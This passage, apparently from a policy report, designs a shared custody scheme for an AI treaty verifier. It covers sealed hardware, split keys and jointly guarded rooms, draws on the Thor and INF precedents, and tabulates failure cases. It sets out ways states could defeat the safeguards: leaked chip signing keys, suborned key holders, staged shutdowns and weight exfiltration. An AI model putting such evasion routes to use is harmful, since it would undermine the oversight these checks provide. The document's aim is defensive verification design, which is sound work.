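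Such an enclosure is difficult to build around a whole AI server. A server with eight B200 GPUs gives off around 14 kilowatts of heat, so the enclosure needs openings for cooling as well as for power and data cables, and an attacker might get in through any of them. Scher and Thiergart rated tamper-evident measures, such as seals and cameras, as highly feasible within one to five years, but counted tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties.

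*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that tamper evidence is enough for verification. This makes sense when the aim is to count computation across thousands of chips, because a state would have to open many boxes to hide a large training run, and inspectors would notice. But if a verifier's weights are secret, opening one box is enough to expose them, so the enclosure has to cut the power and erase the keys before anyone reaches the chips.

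Open chip designs would reduce the risk of a hidden backdoor and the dependence on one country's companies. Engineers from both sides could study every circuit, but they would still have to confirm that the factory made the chip they had studied, which is hard with modern processors. The forum post describes a research programme for open protected hardware in which the signing component alone is a four-year project and the full chip still needs a feasibility study. Neither will be ready for an agreement in the next few years.

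Duplicate runs, like those the states would use if each had its own copy, could begin much sooner. Engineers would first have to make American and Chinese chips give matching results. The states would then run the model on one server with each kind of chip and accept a verdict only if both servers gave it. To pass off a false verdict, A would have to corrupt a chip made by B's companies as well as one made by its own. The two chip designs should not be too closely related, though. The Chinese company Hygon, for example, based its server processors on a design that AMD licensed to it in 2016, so some flaws might affect both companies' chips.

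According to the forum post, running the same program with more operators makes false results easier to catch but secrets easier to steal. The risk is greater between rivals, because each state should assume that its rival can read anything that runs on the rival's own chips. Running a verifier on both states' chips would in effect give both states the weights, so duplicate runs are suitable only when identical copies would be acceptable.

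### Unplugging the machine

None of these measures stops A from shutting down the verifier by unplugging the machine, as it could under ordinary sole custody. An enclosure that erases its keys when disturbed also gives A a new excuse for a shutdown, since A could knock the box hard enough to trigger the erasure and make it look like an accident.

Sealed hardware also creates new ways to block access from a distance. Whoever runs the key broker can stop the verifier by not renewing its permission. The chip maker might be able to do the same, because the broker refuses any chip whose certificate the maker has revoked. If the maker is American, a US government order could stop a verifier abroad. A and B could prevent this by keeping their own list of accepted certificates and changing it only when both agree, though the verifier might then keep trusting a chip whose certificate the maker had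 good reason to revoke.

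## Combining several arrangements

Sealed hardware can't stop its custodian from unplugging it, and a split key no longer protects the weights once the model is running. But the two serve different purposes, so A and B can use both. One party can store the encrypted file while others hold the key and another party runs the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware custody of weights could support verification among several states, but calls it "not a complete solution on its own". Scher and Thiergart likewise expected that mechanisms with gaps could work well together.

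Rivals can also share control physically, with locks and guards. Two Cold War cases show what that involves.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

The United States supplied Britain with Thor nuclear missiles under an agreement in the UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1958). Britain owned and operated the missiles, the United States kept custody of the warheads, and the two governments had to decide jointly on any launch. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, with each officer receiving orders through a separate chain of command. This arrangement lasted until the last of the 60 missiles came off duty in August 1963.

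In practice, the British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in a launch, and Twigge and Scott think a British crew might have been able to arm a missile without that person. They find it almost inconceivable that anyone could have got round the British veto. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Another officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played".

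Planners had first meant to keep the warheads in a central store, which would have been safer, but preparing the missiles would then have taken 57 hours, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads. A and B would face similar pressure to keep the verifier loaded all year if they expected to need an answer quickly in a crisis.

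A two-key rule suits a missile better than a verifier. Either ally could keep a Thor missile on the ground by refusing to turn its key, but with a verifier, A could refuse in order to deny B a check. The rule is therefore better reserved for approving new versions. Thor is also weak evidence that rivals could share control in this way, because Britain and the United States were allies preparing for the same war.

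### Inspectors at the factory gate

In 1987, two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but not enter the plant.

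The Votkinsk plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which was legal. The two missiles left the plant in similar canisters. The Americans could have a canister opened eight times a year. They also planned to use a machine called CargoScan to X-ray every railcar that carried a missile.

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviet side disagreed. Lifflander, who was an inspector at the plant, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials worried about how X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what the images might reveal of its design. A railcar that came out on 1 March waited in the American compound for eight days while both sides watched it. On 9 March the Soviets took it away without a scan, and they later did the same with two more. The inspectors measured the railcars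 and protested but couldn't stop them from leaving, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The two governments then sent experts to the plant. The experts settled the dispute in five days, and scanning began by the end of the month.

A protest was a reasonable response to a missile because the Americans might still have found it later. It would be useless against a technician leaving with a copy of the weights, so the verifier's guards would need to be able to block the door and cut the power.

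The inspectors could also stay only as long as the host had agreed. INF monitoring ended at both plants in May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the American agency that ran the inspections. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, which did not allow X-rays, and left on 4 December 2009, the day before the treaty expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that Russia wanted no such monitoring in the next treaty.

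### Guarding a room together

A and B could require guards from both states to be present to open the verifier's room, as with Thor's keys, and have them watch it continuously, as at Votkinsk. Either team could cut the power if it saw somebody tampering with the machine. A could also cut the power to avoid a check, so the treaty should let B demand a rerun within a day and should count repeated shutdowns as refusals. Each team also needs its own record. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors made two originals of every report, and each side kept one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

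Keeping two guards from each state on duty at all times takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each. The real number would be higher because the site would also need other staff. The American team at Votkinsk included engineers, linguists, medical staff and chefs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The guards can't leave the room empty between checks, because somebody could plant a device in it.

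### One combined design

The following design is an illustration, and no government is known to have proposed it. It assumes that A and B trained the verifier together and then destroyed every readable copy, so no original remains in A's laboratory.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Storing the encrypted verifier | A, B and N1, with one copy each |
| Holding the key | A and B with two shares each, N1 and N2 with one each; any four shares open it |
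| Running the model | One sealed server in N1, in a room that A and B guard together |
| Requesting a check | A or B alone |
| Approving a new version | A and B together |

A check would go as follows:

1. A or B sends a signed request, and guards from both states open the room.
2. Each team hashes the encrypted file on its own computer. This confirms that nobody has swapped the file, without exposing the weights.
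3. The server signs a report on the program it is running. Both teams of guards tell every key holder, separately, whether the report came from the machine in front of them.
4. The key holders send at least four shares, encrypted so that only this server can read them. The server recovers the key, decrypts the weights and checks their hash before loading them. It then deletes the key.
5. The states send their encrypted logs, and the verifier gives one word on each state. The answer leaves on a single optical fibre, which a glass splitter divides so that both teams see the same signal.
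6. The operators fill the server's memory with random numbers and ask for some of them back. A server that had kept the weights would not have room for all the numbers.

The splitter and the method of erasing memory come from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. It estimates that erasing the working memory of a few hundred AI chips takes tens of minutes and erasing their disks takes hours, so the verifier's server should have no disks.

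### Five things that could go wrong

| Event | What is lost | What still works | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's agents copy an encrypted disk | Nothing usable | Everything | Perhaps nobody |
| N1's government seizes the site between checks | The room, one encrypted copy and one key share | Two copies and five shares, but no checks without another room | Everyone, at once |
| A withdraws during a crisis | A's logs, guards and two shares | B and the neutrals can still load the model | Everyone, at once |
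| A suborns N2 | B's power to get a check that A opposes | Checks that A accepts, and the secrecy of the weights | Nobody, until N2 withholds its share |
| The chip maker's signing key leaks | The server's proof of which program it is running | The split key, the guards and the hash of the stored file | Possibly only the thief |

A gains nothing from a stolen copy of the disk because it already has the same encrypted file. Spies from a third country would gain slightly more, since they could keep the file in case the key leaked later.

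If N1 seizes the site between checks, it gets only an encrypted file and one of the four shares it would need to decrypt it. A seizure during a check could also give N1 the readable weights, unless a guard cut the power in time.

If the seized room is the only one that can run the model, all checks stop. A and B still have two good copies and enough shares to open them, but no place where both would trust them to be opened. Finding a new host and equipping a room could take a long time. At Votkinsk, CargoScan was not in use until almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. The Soviet inspectors in Utah worked with a tape measure and a measuring rod until their equipment arrived, but the verifier has no such simple substitute. A second guarded room in N2 would cut the interruption to about a day, but both rooms would have to be guarded all year.

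Losing N1's share also gives each rival a veto. A and N2 have only three shares between them, and so do B and N2, so A and B now need each other. If A expected to fail its next check, it might welcome the seizure or even arrange it.

After A withdraws, B, N1 and N2 together hold exactly the four shares needed, so A can't lock B out. But A has stopped sending logs, and B's main reason for wanting the verifier was to read them. B can still use it to show other countries that B itself is keeping to the limit. With A's guards gone, B and the neutrals could also copy the weights. To prevent this, A might insist that the server shut down whenever one team leaves, but A could then stop all checks by calling its guards home.

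If A corrupts the neutral party N2, A can block any check under the four-of-six rule but still can't open the weights. N2 could blame the blocked check on a broken smart card, and B might never learn the real reason.

It would be worse if A got N1 to collude, because N1 also hosts the site. N1's police could hold B's guards at the gate while A's guards stayed with the running server. A and B could reduce this danger by giving N1's share to a country that has no part in running the site. N1 doesn't need an encrypted copy either, since A or B can bring one on a drive.

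If the key holders relied only on the signed report, someone who stole the signing key could trick them into sending their shares to an ordinary computer. In the combined arrangement, the guards must also confirm that the report came from the server in the room, so a thief in another building would fail. But B could no longer trust the report to show what the real server was running. It would have to rely on its guards having watched the operators load the right program.

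Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a further safeguard that would survive such a leak. Devices on every cable would hash whatever enters or leaves a data centre, and the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Such a device on the verifier's single fibre would expose any attempt to send out a terabyte of weights along with the one-word answers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

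### What the extra parts cost

Critics could fairly say that this design has too many parts. A check needs N1's cooperation, both teams of guards, enough key shares, a working server and a working data link. Suppose that each of these six things is available on 98 per cent of days, independently of the others. All six are then available on

0.98<sup>6</sup> ≈ 89 per cent

of days, so the verifier is out of use for about 42 days a year. A single machine with the same 98 per cent reliability would be out of use for about seven.

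Adding a safeguard reduces the risk of theft only if a thief must defeat it as well as the others. To steal the weights from the running server, a thief must get past both the guards and the sealed hardware. If each fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25 per cent of the time. Splitting the key among more countries wouldn't lower that figure, because a thief at the server doesn't need the key.

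Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of mechanisms that could handle verification alone, so three layers give three independent chances of catching a cheat. The combined design has much less redundancy, because the split key protects the stored file while the guards and the hardware protect the server. A thief can choose whichever target is easier, so A and B should put most of their effort into the running server, which is harder to protect.

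An arrangement with more parts also needs more people. If each rival kept 30 people at the site, as at Votkinsk, and each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being recruited by a spy each year, the yearly chance of at least one recruit would be about 6 per cent. For a staff of 12 it would be about 1 per cent. One corrupt guard can't do much while the other side's guards are watching, but a corrupt engineer might. Good engineers would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

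Some of the parts can also fail together. N1 provides the room, one copy and one share, so a hostile government there would affect all three. Every key holder relies on the same two teams of guards to identify the server. A second room would remove the dependence on one site, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that each additional evaluation site is another place where secrets could leak.

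Each new device also gives the parties something else to argue about. A dispute over CargoScan delayed verification at Votkinsk for weeks, even though the two governments had signed a detailed agreement on its use that December. The combined design has at least half a dozen devices that A could declare unready. For a near-frontier verifier, the protection against theft may still justify the trouble, but negotiators should drop any part that doesn't change the outcome of any specific event, such as N1's encrypted copy.

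### A simpler arrangement for a weak verifier

If the agreement needs only a modest verifier built on published weights, A and B can drop most of the design. Each downloads the same model, adds the same instructions, checks the hash and keeps its own copy. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) makes the same point about people who test AI models with secret questions. They can run an open model on their own machines, and they need sealed hardware only when the developer wants to keep the weights secret.

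A and B would still need a guarded room for reading secret logs, but they would not need a split key, a neutral host or a chip maker's signature. Three of the five events could therefore no longer harm the verifier. Copying a disk would be harmless, since anyone can download the model. If A withdrew, B would keep a working verifier but lose access to A's logs, as in the elaborate design.

This arrangement suits a treaty that relies on full accounts and random reruns, and it would be quicker to set up. Scher and Thiergart estimated that if a government prioritized verification, it could have minimal versions of many mechanisms within months but would need a few years for more robust ones. A and B could start with identical copies of a weak verifier and move to the combined design only if they later agreed on rules that the weak verifier couldn't check.
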